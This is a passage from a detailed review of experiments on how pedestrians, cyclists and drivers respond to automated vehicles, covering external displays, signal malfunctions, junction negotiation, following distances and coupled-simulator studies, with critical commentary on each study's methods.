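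Distance can also outweigh a display. In *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, people judged images of a driverless car with a red or green display, and 25% of their decisions went against the display. They tended to go against a green display when the car was close, and sometimes went against a red one when the car was far away. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* reports that when a car kept a constant speed, the time gap influenced crossing decisions more than the size, pattern or speed of the moving light. However, its printed counts show people refusing a 5-second gap more often than a 2.5-second one, so the labels may be swapped.

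The most likely explanation for these differences is that people rely on the display more when the car's movement is hard to judge. In the CAVE experiment, a fast car appeared from behind a bend, and in the online study, participants watched a few seconds of flat video, whereas Dey and colleagues' participants could watch a real car. No single experiment has compared these situations, so this explanation remains a guess.

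### What malfunctions do to trust

One wrong signal lowers trust sharply but often briefly. In the study by Holländer and colleagues, participants rated safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car lower after the malfunction, but the ratings recovered in the next trial. At the end of the session, seven of the nine people who had experienced a malfunction said the car had behaved as they expected.

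Repeated malfunctions have a larger effect. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* describes an experiment with 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77. They imagined crossing an empty parking space while watching videos of a car approaching through the car park at 15 km/h. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would yield. The car then either drove straight past or began to turn into the space.

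In the first 18 trials, the light always matched what the car did. In the next 18, it was wrong six times. Sometimes the sweeping light came on but the car drove past, and at other times the light stayed steady but the car turned into the participant's path.

| | Before the trials | After 18 correct trials | After 18 more, six of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
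| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | not measured | 5.69 | 4.22 |
| Reported vigilance towards the display (0 to 100) | not measured | 88 | 91 |

Trust ended up below its starting point, but some of the loss may have had little to do with the display. The car's turn indicator came on together with the sweeping light, so when the light failed to change, the car also seems to have turned without indicating, which would make people distrust even a car with no display.

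Older participants trusted the display more than younger ones throughout (an average of 5.2 versus 4.3), and their ratings of its usefulness fell less after the malfunctions. The researchers interpret this as a tendency towards over-reliance, and suggest that older people may have had more trouble remembering how often the display had failed. Over-reliance would be worrying because older pedestrians need longer to get out of the way. But the drop in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups, and the paper reports only ratings, not whether older people kept crossing when the display was wrong.

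Trust sometimes recovers more slowly than behaviour. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), participants watched videos and indicated when they would cross. After the car failed to yield, their crossing behaviour soon returned to normal, but their trust took longer to recover. People who say they distrust a car may therefore already be crossing in front of it as they did before it failed to yield.

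### Later lights, plainer messages and training

One proposed remedy is to switch the display on only after braking has begun, so that pedestrians can check it against the vehicle's movement. The CAVE experiment gives this little support. The late light misled the same share of people as the early one at the first failure, and a larger share at the second. A one-second delay may be too short to help, because the braking is still hard to see by then.

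A display could instead come on only after the car has stopped. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, tested a message of this kind, "Ugokimasen" (Japanese for "not moving"), which blinked twice before the car set off again. Such a message cannot lead anyone to step in front of a car that is still approaching, and it addresses the worry that a stationary car might suddenly move. However, pedestrians lose the time they would save if the display came on early.

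Another proposal is for the display to describe what the car is doing instead of advising the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues chose their wording partly because they did not want the car to command people, which would raise questions of liability. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* provides some evidence for this approach, as "Braking" misled far fewer people about a second lane than "Walk" did.

But an accurate display can still mislead. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* compared a display that meant "I am braking" with one that meant "I intend to yield to you". Both helped people recognise a yielding car, but participants repeatedly took the braking display to mean that the car was yielding when it was slowing for another reason. They rated the two displays equally good to use, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the problem. Lee and colleagues' flashing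 headlights had the same weakness. People walked in front of the car even though the headlights correctly indicated braking every time.

A display of intent avoids this confusion if the car can identify whom it is stopping for. It also makes an unlit display more informative, because a car that brakes without lighting it is probably stopping for something else. In the same experiment, both displays stayed off when the car failed to yield, which drew attention to the failure. This works only if people know that the car has a display, and in mixed traffic an unlit car may not have one. An active signal that the car will not yield would remove that doubt. In *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs*, a video experiment with 25 people, displays that gave this signal did better than no display.

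Researchers most readily recommend training as a remedy, but they have tested only part of it. Liu and colleagues ran a hidden-driver study in Japan, using a real left-hand-drive car that looked driverless. Mirrored film concealed the driver, and the car had a dummy steering wheel on the right. It moved through a closed car park at about 4 km/h and always stopped for the participant.

The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, each crossed in front of the car five times under each of four conditions: with a visible "driver" who waved them on, with no driver or display, with the display, and with the display after the researchers had explained it. People strongly agreed that the car's intention was easy to understand in 59% of the trials with the waving driver, 23% of those without a driver or display, and 54% of those with the unexplained display. After the explanation, understanding improved further,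 and people reported the same levels of safety, trust and hesitation as with the driver.

However, the explanation always came last, after participants had encountered the display five times, so practice may explain some of the improvement. More importantly, the display was never wrong. The experiment shows that an explanation makes people more comfortable with a display, but not that it makes them check the car. If knowing what a signal means leads to over-reliance, an explanation could make it worse.

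Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limits of displays as well, including that a lit display may be meant for another pedestrian or for a zebra crossing farther down the road. None of these experiments tested whether such a warning keeps people from stepping out. The nearest evidence comes from the CAVE experiment, where experiencing one failure cut the number of people on the road from 19 at the first failure to 5 at the second. But the second failure came only 13 trials after the first, so it is not known how long the caution would have lasted.

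## Cyclists and drivers in the simulator

Cyclists and drivers are already moving when they meet an AV, so they have to judge it as they approach, whereas a pedestrian can wait at the kerb as long as they like and stop within a step. Researchers have studied cyclists and drivers much less than pedestrians. In the most direct comparison, Colley and colleagues put the same 40 people in all three roles and fitted the AV with the same light band each time.

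### One display, three roles

Each participant completed 18 trials, covering the three roles with and without the light band and at three levels of distraction. The levels were no added distraction, virtual people standing nearby, and a cyclist or pedestrian crossing the participant's path.

As pedestrians, participants crossed a two-lane road on which one AV eventually stopped for them. As drivers, they faced the AV and turned left at the German junction where three vehicles deadlock because each has to wait for another. As cyclists, they rode straight across a junction on a bicycle path and had right of way over AVs that turned right across the path from the road beside them.

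The paper's main text describes the light band as unexplained, but the instructions in its appendix told participants that the light would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". The results therefore show how people respond to a signal whose meaning they know.

| | Without light band | With light band |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
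| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers: time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists: time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |
| Pedestrians: time before entering the street | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Ratings of trust and perceived safety improved in every role, and the analysis showed no sign that the gains depended on the role. But with the light band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, while cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later.

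The drivers' result is the easiest to explain. No rule determines who goes first at the deadlocked junction, and the light served the same purpose as a human driver's wave. *Investigating the Effects of External Communication*, a headset study with 17 drivers, also found that a display shortened passing times at a deadlocked junction.

The cyclists already had the right of way, but a cyclist who has read that the light will blink when the car lets them cross may slow down and wait for it instead of riding on. The timing of the light would make this worse. Some participants complained that it came on at the last second, and according to one caption in the paper, it blinked once the car had fully stopped. But the delay could also mean that cyclists were taking more care, as they looked at the AV more when it had a light band, except when people were standing nearby. The recorded times can't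 be used to distinguish useful caution from needless waiting.

The pedestrians' times are harder to interpret. They had read that one of the vehicles would stop for them, and no AV was due to stop in the first 18 seconds. Yet on average they entered the street after 13 to 18 seconds, depending on the distraction. If both times are measured from the start of the trial, many people crossed in an earlier gap, so the display could not have affected them.

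A rise in trust therefore did not predict whether people would go sooner, later or at the same time. The light band also affected trust and perceived safety more than it affected entry times. On a standard scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every score in one condition is higher than every score in the other), its effect was about 0.4 for trust and perceived safety, 0.16 for the drivers' entry times and 0.11 for the cyclists'.

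The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit. Participants rated "the system" after reading whether the AVs would communicate through an additional display. When there was no display, they may have given lower ratings because the car lacked equipment. They could also easily guess which version the researchers expected to do better.

Every AV that the participants had to deal with yielded, so more trust was always the right response. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a cyclist who has come to rely on the light would notice an AV about to turn across their path. The AVs also stopped in the same places each time, and participants soon learned where. No participant was over 30. Older cyclists may find it harder to look over their shoulder or brake quickly, and might respond differently to a car beside them.

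Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all road users. The young adults in their study liked the same design whether they were acting as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, but it clearly saved time only for drivers.

### What is different on a bicycle

A cyclist approaching a junction has less time than a pedestrian to decide whether a car will turn, because a pedestrian can stand still while deciding. At 18 km/h, a cyclist covers 5 metres per second. A cyclist who takes a second to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, half of it covered before braking begins. If they are 15 metres from the junction, they have one second to decide whether the car beside them will turn.

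A car that turns across a cyclist's path often starts beside or behind them, so they have to turn their head away from the road ahead to see it. A cyclist level with the car's rear door can't see a display on its front, which is a good reason to run the light band around all four sides.

Cyclists have a reason to keep moving because a bicycle becomes less stable as it slows, and a cyclist who stops has to put a foot down and then build up speed again. A simulator bicycle cannot fall over, so its rider has much less reason to keep moving. Colley and colleagues' participants also complained that the simulator bicycle's brakes were too slow.

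These features may explain why people gave lower ratings as cyclists. Their trust averaged 3.21, compared with 3.53 as pedestrians, and their perceived safety averaged 0.87, compared with 1.23 as pedestrians and 1.28 as drivers. But participants faced only one traffic situation in each role, so the lower ratings could come from cycling itself, from the slow brakes or from the right-turning car, which would worry most people.

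Eye tracking suggests that the light band helped draw cyclists' attention to the AV when something else was competing for their attention. When pedestrians were crossing ahead, cyclists' first look at the AV came at about 7 seconds without the light band and 3.7 seconds with it, as estimated by a statistical model. At the other two levels of distraction, the light band made almost no difference.

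One right-turn experiment does not represent cycling in general. When a car overtakes, the cyclist needs to know how much room it will leave, not who goes first, and a light that means "I will yield" does not show this. An overtaking experiment would have to measure swerving, braking and perceived safety at different passing distances. Right-turn experiments also need trials in which the AV does not yield. Colley and colleagues mention earlier work with cyclists by Hou and colleagues, in which some messages meant that the vehicle would not yield.

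Electric bicycles are another gap. Azimi and Tavakoli note that most bicycle simulators do not fully reproduce their motor assistance or acceleration. A rider at 25 km/h needs almost 17 metres to stop, compared with 10 for a slower rider with the same reaction time and braking rate, so findings from slower riders may not apply. Researchers can avoid some of the simulators' limits by having cyclists meet real cars that look driverless, or by connecting a bicycle rig to a real AV, as in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists using a coupled In-the-Loop Test*.

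### Meeting three kinds of automated vehicle at a junction

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether drivers prefer an AV that responds to what they do. Fifty people from New York City, with an average age of 27, wore a headset and used a steering wheel and pedals. Another six dropped out because of motion sickness. In each of 12 trials, the participant and an AV approached a junction with yield signs on both roads. The AV matched the participant's speed so that they arrived at about the same time.

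The AV then behaved in one of three ways:

- The adaptive AV used a neural network trained on earlier simulator drives in which two people had met at a junction. If the network judged that it should not cross yet, the AV kept slowing and checked again.
- The "always yield" AV slowed down, crept forward at a constant low speed until it reached the edge of the junction, and then drove through.
- The "never yield" AV drove straight through.

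All three looked the same and came in random order. At three of the four junction layouts, the AV had the legal right of way for half the participants, and the participant had it for the other half. In the fourth layout, both vehicles turned left from opposite directions, and neither clearly had the right of way.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues later analysed the same drives in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) and published counts of who went first. The totals show how much the AV's behaviour affected who went first.

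| Share of trials in which the human driver went first | Adaptive | Always yields | Never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 58% | 76% | 5% |
| AV had right of way | 45% | 72% | 4% |
| Driver had right of way | 69% | 81% | 5% |

Right of way made a large difference only with the adaptive AV. Its network could learn this pattern from human drivers, so nobody had to program the rule separately. The "always yield" AV still went first in almost a quarter of its trials, because some drivers also waited and the AV eventually proceeded.

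Participants found the adaptive AV more relaxing and less stressful than the other two. The "never yield" AV was the most stressful, and 20 people called it aggressive. But participants reported the most hesitation with the "always yield" AV, about 0.4 points more on the rating scale than with either of the others. One participant said it moved so slowly and steadily that they could not tell whether it would wait or pass. Another compared it with Waymo cars in San Francisco, saying they and the car had sometimes sat facing each other for up to 30 seconds.

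This is weaker evidence against polite AVs than it appears, because the "always yield" AV crept forward, which drivers may do to show that they are about to go. An AV that stopped early and stayed stopped could have been just as polite without being ambiguous.

Yang and colleagues attribute the adaptive AV's advantage to its familiar behaviour. It did score highest for familiarity, at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for "never yield" and 7.3 for "always yield". But of the people who objected to the "never yield" AV, all but two recognised its behaviour when asked, because they expected such driving in New York. One gave it 10 for familiarity after a trial they had found very stressful. Drivers can therefore be familiar with behaviour they dislike. The adaptive AV may have done better because it left room when people needed it and moved when they held back.

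Asked in interviews how they decide whether to yield, 46 of the 50 participants mentioned who arrived first and 36 mentioned which way the other vehicle was turning. Only four mentioned the legal rule that when two vehicles arrive together from different sides, a driver must yield to the one on the right. An AV that follows this rule could therefore surprise most of these drivers by going first.

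### How response maps describe the exchange

Broaddus and colleagues used response maps, an idea from game theory, to describe how encounters unfolded, which ratings of people's feelings don't show. A response map gives one player's action for each situation the two players can be in. Here, the action is how hard the human driver accelerates or brakes, and the situation is where both vehicles have been over the past few seconds.

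The researchers assumed that the driver's action at time *t* is a weighted sum:

*u*(*t*) = *w*ₕ · *x*ₕ + *w*ₐ · *x*ₐ + *b*

The action *u* ranges from −1 for the hardest braking to +1 for the hardest acceleration. The lists *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ contain the positions of the human-driven vehicle and the AV over a three-second window, which ends half a second before *t* to allow for the driver's reaction time. The weights *w*ₕ and *w*ₐ determine how much each past position counts, and *b* is a constant. The two vehicles together have about 240 weights, because each has 20 positions per second and two coordinates per position.

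The team found the weights that best matched the recorded driving for each combination of junction layout, AV type and outcome (driver first or AV first). Of the 42 combinations, 31 had enough trials. To draw a map, the researchers kept the driver's path fixed, moved the AV's path around the junction and coloured each place red for predicted braking or green for predicted acceleration.

The maps matched expectations in 19 of the 31 combinations. In one example with the adaptive AV, the driver braked as the AV entered the junction, waited with neither pedal pressed while it crossed, and accelerated once it had left, about seven seconds after the start.

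Drivers also responded differently to the AVs in two other layouts. When both vehicles turned left from roads at right angles, drivers braked if the adaptive or "always yield" AV was close. They accelerated with the "never yield" AV, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way by the time they got there. When the vehicles turned left from opposite directions, drivers facing the "always yield" AV accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again. This false start matches the hesitation people reported.

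The false start comes from only 13 trials, in all of which the "always yield" AV ended up going first. The driver went first in the other 36 trials with that AV and layout. The map therefore shows encounters that went wrong, not the typical response to a yielding AV.

The published test of accuracy is also lenient. Broaddus and colleagues predicted each trial from the others and report average squared errors below 1 for every map, out of a possible 4. But a model that always predicted 0, meaning no acceleration or braking, could never have an error above 1 either. Their maps may well do much better than that, but a direct comparison with such a model would have been more convincing.

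The response maps do not fully separate cause from effect. The adaptive AV and the driver respond to each other, so a pattern in their movements may reflect either one's response. Still, a response map gives a prediction for every moment of an encounter, unlike a single entry time, and an engineer can test the prediction against new drives.

### Who goes first on a narrow road

On a street with a vehicle double-parked on each side, two oncoming cars may arrive at the same time with room for only one to pass. German law does not specify who goes first. In Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues' *Passing through the bottleneck* (2019), 46 drivers met an AV in this situation, and they took less time to pass when they were shown who had right of way.

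Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, compared two ways for an AV to signal whether it would yield, a display and a sideways movement. Their 31 participants, aged 23 to 69, drove in a simulator with three screens and a moving seat. The display was an animated arrow, green if the AV was yielding and orange if it was going first. In the sideways movement, the AV shifted one metre towards the edge of the road to yield or towards the centre to go first. The AV used either cue, both or neither. It also slowed from 30 km/h when it yielded and kept its speed otherwise. Each participant met every combination three times.

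Participants took longest to pass a yielding AV that used neither sideways movement nor a display. The sideways movement shortened the passing time, the display shortened it more, and the two together shortened it most. Participants also found the combination easiest to understand.

Geometry helps explain why slowing down alone worked so poorly. From 50 metres away, a car 1.9 metres wide takes up about 2.2 degrees of an oncoming driver's view. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.2 seconds, its image is only about 0.06 degrees smaller than without braking. A one-metre shift to the side takes about the same time but moves the image by more than a degree, almost 20 times as much. The display changes at once, which may be why it saved more time than the movement.

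A driver can rate a signal as understandable and still misunderstand it. *Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a more direct check of understanding for use at junctions. Drivers in a headset simulator chose which statements described what had happened. The options included that the AV would yield, that it expected them to yield and that the traffic lights were faulty.

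Timing mattered on the narrow road too. Rettenmaier and Bengler had their AV signal 1.3 seconds before the driver would have to start braking. They had calculated this as the shortest time in which a person can see the signal, decide and move their foot. Drivers did respond about that fast, but in 122 of 248 approaches they had already braked before the AV signalled. A signal timed this way comes too late to prevent unnecessary braking, and the researchers recommend signalling earlier.

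Signalling early is dangerous if the AV then does something else. The experiment ended with a failure trial in which only the AV's side of the road was blocked, so the AV legally had to give way. The AV showed the green arrow and moved to the edge. Then, 30 metres from the obstacle, it stopped recognising the oncoming car, switched to the orange arrow, moved back towards the centre of its lane and drove on.

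All 31 participants said they had noticed the failure, but 48% crashed. If the trials had measured only whether people noticed the failure, this design would have looked safe. The real crash rate would probably be lower, because the simulated AV did not react to the driver after signalling.

In two earlier experiments, 95% of drivers crashed after a similar failure with a display, and 97% did with sideways movement. Rettenmaier and Bengler credit the improvement to the arrow's change of colour. That is plausible, but the three experiments used different people, and in the latest one the display and the movement changed together. Half the drivers still could not avoid the AV, so the comparison also gives no reason to rely on a corrected signal.

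They advise that an AV should never change its manoeuvre after signalling. An AV cannot always follow this advice, for example if a child runs into the road after the AV has signalled that it will go first. A more workable rule would let the AV switch from going first to yielding, but not from yielding to going first.

Researchers still need to confirm the crash rates outside a simulator. So far, *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports that 24 people driving their own cars also responded to a supposed AV's acceleration and braking.

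### Following distance in mixed traffic

On a motorway, drivers spend more time following other vehicles than negotiating with them. Researchers measure how closely a driver follows by the time gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second avoids a collision only if its time gap is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. Automated trucks that communicate with each other can safely drive closer together than people can, so a driver who copies their short gaps may not have time to brake.

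In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive 12.7 kilometres of motorway in a headset simulator. They recruited the participants, aged 18 to 45, by emailing university students. Each participant drove the route up to four times, with automated trucks making up about 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the surrounding traffic.

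| Share of automated trucks in traffic | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following time spent behind a truck | 7.8% | 15.9% | 25.5% | 47.6% |
| Following time at gaps below 1.5 s | 28.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Same, behind cars only | 29.4% | 31.0% | 29.9% | 24.6% |
| Same, behind trucks only | 16.0% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

Short gaps became less common as the share of trucks rose. Drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to drivers spending more time behind trucks, not to automation making them more careful. The gaps drivers kept behind each type of vehicle did not change significantly.

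The change in traffic probably does not explain the whole effect. On average, drivers kept gaps below 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of their time behind cars and 13.2% of their time behind trucks. If those two figures had stayed constant, the extra time behind trucks would have cut the overall share from about 27% to 21%, a drop of six percentage points rather than the ten observed. The rest comes from slightly longer gaps behind both cars and trucks when the share of trucks was highest, and the experiment could not distinguish those increases from chance.

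The experiment also doesn't show that automation makes people keep their distance from trucks. It had no human-driven trucks for comparison, and a 15-metre truck differs from a car in size as well as in who drives it. Chen and colleagues also note that on real roads, drivers have followed light trucks and vans more closely than cars, the opposite of what happened in this experiment.

Some of the driving was also unrealistic. The simulator recorded 113 near misses or collisions with the vehicle ahead. About 50 of these (44%) were collisions, far more than ordinary drivers have in the roughly 2,800 kilometres driven. The rate of near misses and collisions did not fall as trucks became more common. Most happened where traffic was joining and leaving the motorway and drivers closed in quickly on a slower vehicle, so longer gaps during steady driving would not have prevented them.

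Other simulator studies, which Chen and colleagues summarise, found that drivers do shorten their gaps around AVs. Gouy and colleagues (2014) observed this when people drove next to platoons with short gaps between the vehicles. De Zwart and colleagues (2023) found that time gaps shrank as the share of AVs rose, and Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that drivers followed an AV more closely than a human-driven car.

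These results may have different causes. A driver beside a platoon may come to see its short gaps as normal and copy them. A driver behind an AV has no short gaps to copy, but may expect the AV to brake smoothly and predictably. Copying is the more worrying explanation, because drivers could then also leave short gaps behind ordinary cars.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is not strong evidence against drivers copying short gaps, because its automated trucks aimed to stay three seconds apart, leaving no short gaps to copy. A proper test would vary the gaps within platoons while keeping the number of platoons constant, then measure how closely people follow ordinary cars.

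Separating AVs from other traffic is one possible remedy. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2022) tested this with 51 people, who drove on a three-lane motorway with no AVs, with AV platoons in any lane, or with platoons only in a dedicated lane. Drivers can still see platoons in a separate lane, however, and according to Chen and colleagues' summary, people driving next to such lanes also shortened their time gaps.

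In Chen and colleagues' experiment, stable differences between drivers accounted for more than half of the variation in the main driving measures, including speed and following distance. The experimental conditions, which varied the traffic and road layout, and the order of the drives together accounted for at most a tenth. An average driver is therefore a poor predictor of how mixed traffic will behave.

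### Do drivers take advantage of cautious vehicles?

Drivers could exploit a cautious AV, as pedestrians might, by pulling out, turning or cutting in front of it and expecting it to brake. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) tested this with 36 drivers, grouped by driving style as aggressive, moderate or defensive. They turned left and changed lanes in traffic where 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the vehicles were AVs, all of which drove defensively.

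As the share of AVs rose, aggressive drivers became more willing to turn left without yielding. When changing lanes, both aggressive and moderate drivers took more advantage of the AVs' caution. Defensive drivers did not change their behaviour in either situation. If this pattern holds on real roads, the people who already drive most aggressively would be responsible for most of this behaviour.

The 36 participants were split into three groups, so the differences between driving styles are based on few drivers. A defensive AV may also leave more room than a human driver, so somebody who turns in front of it may be using a larger gap rather than taking advantage of the AV. As with pedestrians, a clear test needs human-driven cars that leave the same amount of room.

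Yang and colleagues' junction experiment does not settle this either. When the AV had right of way, participants went ahead of the "always yield" AV in 72% of trials and ahead of the adaptive one in 45%. But the "always yield" AV had already slowed almost to a stop, so these drivers may have gone first only because it was yielding to them. All three AVs also looked alike, so participants could not learn which one would give way and plan for it.

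Being able to recognise an AV can make drivers more careful. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers on the minor road of a T-junction had to find a gap in the main traffic. The researchers varied how defensively the AVs drove and whether drivers could distinguish them from ordinary cars. Drivers waited for larger gaps when the AVs were both recognisable and less defensive.

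The researchers then added this behaviour to a computer simulation of traffic. When they left out how drivers adapt to AVs, they underestimated delays on the minor road by up to 75%. An AV that drives assertively to avoid being exploited can therefore delay other drivers, because they wait longer before pulling out.

Drivers seem to adjust their driving to how they expect an AV to behave, and those expectations depend on whether they can tell it is an AV. An external light band makes AVs easier to recognize. This might help an oncoming driver at a deadlocked junction, but it might also help an impatient driver identify which car is likely to brake. To test for these effects, researchers would need to have people drive among AVs with and without light bands.

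## Experiments in which two or more people meet live

On a real street, a driver might slow down when a pedestrian edges off the kerb, the pedestrian might step out or wait for a clearer signal, and the driver would respond in turn. A car that follows a script cannot negotiate in this way. Yang, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *A Distributed Simulation Study to Examine Vehicle–Pedestrian Interactions*, object that research has focused on how one road user reacts instead of how two interact.

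*Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange that a fixed script cannot produce. A driver in a hurry slows a little at a zebra crossing, sees the pedestrian hesitate and speeds up again. The pedestrian now doubts it is safe to cross, and the driver stops after both have lost time.

Coupled simulation, also called distributed simulation, joins two or more simulators so that several people can meet live on the same virtual street and respond to one another. Researchers can instead program a car to react, like the adaptive AV in the drives that Broaddus and colleagues analysed, but how closely its reactions resemble a person's then depends on the model that controls it.

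Some evidence suggests that a live partner changes behaviour. Kalantari and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Lyu and colleagues that compared human drivers with an AV. The drivers had instructions to keep going unless the pedestrian stepped into the road, while the AV kept going regardless. Pedestrians crossed less often in front of the AV. They may have learned that it would not respond, or been warier of automation. If they had learned that it would not respond, scripted cars make pedestrians look more cautious than they are with human drivers.

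Most experiments that pair a driver with a pedestrian involve no AV. They show how two people settle who goes first, a process that AVs have to take part in.

### How two simulators share a street

Each simulator draws the same street from its own participant's viewpoint. Many times a second, it sends that person's position and movements over a network and receives everyone else's.

Messages between the two simulators take time to arrive. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so with that delay the pedestrian would see it 1.3 metres behind its position in the driver's simulator. The delays also add up, because the driver sees the pedestrian step out a tenth of a second late and the pedestrian sees the driver's response another tenth of a second late. In a close call, one simulator might show the driver reaching the crossing first while the other shows the pedestrian first.

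In Leeds, Sadraei, Romano and colleagues (2020) connected the CAVE to a desktop driving simulator (*Vehicle-pedestrian interaction*). Kalantari and colleagues later used a much more elaborate driving simulator, with a Jaguar cab inside a four-metre dome on a moving platform. Ten cameras tracked 14 markers that each pedestrian wore from head to feet. The driver saw the markers as pink spheres, which showed the pedestrian's position, posture and movement. The pedestrian saw a car with nobody at the wheel.

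A driver could have noticed a raised arm, but neither person could see the other's face, which suits a study of movement cues. For the pedestrian, the encounter also looked much like meeting a driverless car, except that they knew somebody was driving.

### Who goes first in Leeds

Kalantari and colleagues recruited 32 pairs, with drivers aged 21 to 50 and pedestrians aged 19 to 34. The members of each pair never met, but both knew the other was a real person. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe.

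The pedestrian stood behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped to the kerb, where the driver and pedestrian could first see each other. Only the pedestrian could hear the tone, which sounded when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing. Half the encounters took place at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked spot. Each pair met 40 times after practice. A fault lost one encounter, leaving 1,279 recorded.

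The pedestrian went first in 836 of the encounters (65%). There were no collisions, and drivers had to brake harshly or swerve in fewer than 1%.

At zebra crossings, every pedestrian went first when the gap was 5 seconds or more. Without a zebra crossing, nearly a fifth still waited when the gap was 7 seconds, although walking across the 4.5-metre lane takes only about 3.2 seconds. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra second of gap multiplied the odds that the pedestrian would go first by about 6.4. Removing the zebra crossing had the same effect as shortening the gap by 2.7 seconds.

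Pedestrians who went first set off an average of 0.15 seconds sooner where there was no zebra crossing. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that zebra crossings produced more standoffs, because a driver in a hurry might test whether the pedestrian would insist on their priority. But without a zebra crossing, hesitant pedestrians were more likely to end up going second, and excluding them would also lower the average time.

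The team also tested whether personality affects who goes first. Participants completed questionnaires on sensation seeking (a taste for intense and new experiences) and on how much they cared about other people's gains compared with their own. The difference in concern for others had no significant effect on who went first. However, nobody in the sample was strongly selfish, so the team could not test what happens when a selfish driver meets a selfish pedestrian.

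Pedestrians who scored lower than their driver on sensation seeking went first more often, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers suggest that these pedestrians met faster cars, which can make people accept shorter gaps. But they describe the cars as faster in the other group, and speed had no significant effect when they added it to the model.

Stable differences between pairs accounted for 43% of the variation that the model's other factors left unexplained. Some of these differences may come from habit rather than personality. A driver who yields in the first few encounters teaches the pedestrian to step out in later ones, whereas strangers on a street rarely have 40 encounters in which to learn how the other behaves.

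### Braking and sideways movement as cues

In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked at how drivers moved during live encounters with pedestrians. Pedestrians tended to go first when drivers braked either early and gently or late and hard, but the car often went first when drivers braked late and gently.

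Drivers also drifted sideways, slightly away from the pedestrian when they did not yield and towards the pedestrian when they did. The researchers suggest that drivers unconsciously carry over habits from walking. A simpler explanation for the drift away is that drivers leave more room when passing somebody at the kerb. The directions match those of Rettenmaier and Bengler's AV, which moved towards the edge of the road to yield. Yang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, which includes the study, presents braking and sideways movement as ways for AVs to communicate without a display.

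Yang, Lee and colleagues found that these cues influenced pedestrians' decisions more than zebra crossings did. This finding is less certain than those about the gap and the zebra crossing, because the experimenters controlled the gap and the crossing but left the braking to the drivers. A driver who sees the pedestrian standing still has less reason to brake hard, so late, gentle braking may result from the pedestrian's waiting as well as cause it.

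Coupled simulators show natural reactions, but researchers give up control over those reactions. Scripted cars are still better for measuring how braking affects pedestrians. The two methods agree on the direction of this effect, since Tian and colleagues' participants also crossed earlier when a scripted car braked early.

### The Leeds pairs and recorded traffic

*Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* (Kalantari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the pairs with people on real streets in the same city. In May 2022, camera sensors on lamp posts recorded two zebra crossings for a week each. One was ordinary. The other was staggered, with a refuge in the middle of the road, so people crossed one direction of traffic at a time, as in the simulator.

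An algorithm picked out 813 possible encounters. The researchers then watched the videos and removed 251, including those with groups of three or more pedestrians and those in which the pedestrian had not turned towards the crossing before the car reached it.

| | Coupled simulators | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,279, from 32 pairs | 562 |
| Type of crossing | staggered zebra and unmarked | staggered zebra (319) and ordinary zebra (243) |
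| Car's speed when the encounter began | mostly 12–15 m/s | mostly 0–12 m/s |
| Driver's average delay when the pedestrian went first | 4.5 s | 2.6 s |
| Pedestrians' walking speed | slower | faster |

In both settings, pedestrians went first more often when the gap was longer, and drivers lost less time. The share of pedestrians who went first at each gap correlated at 0.94 between the simulator and the staggered crossing. This is weaker evidence of agreement than 0.94 suggests, because it compares only five points on two rising curves, which would correlate strongly even if one were well above the other. The small differences between the settings at each gap are more convincing. The clearest exception was at 5 seconds, where pedestrians in real traffic went first less often. The researchers attribute this to sensor errors or unknown factors but could not confirm it.

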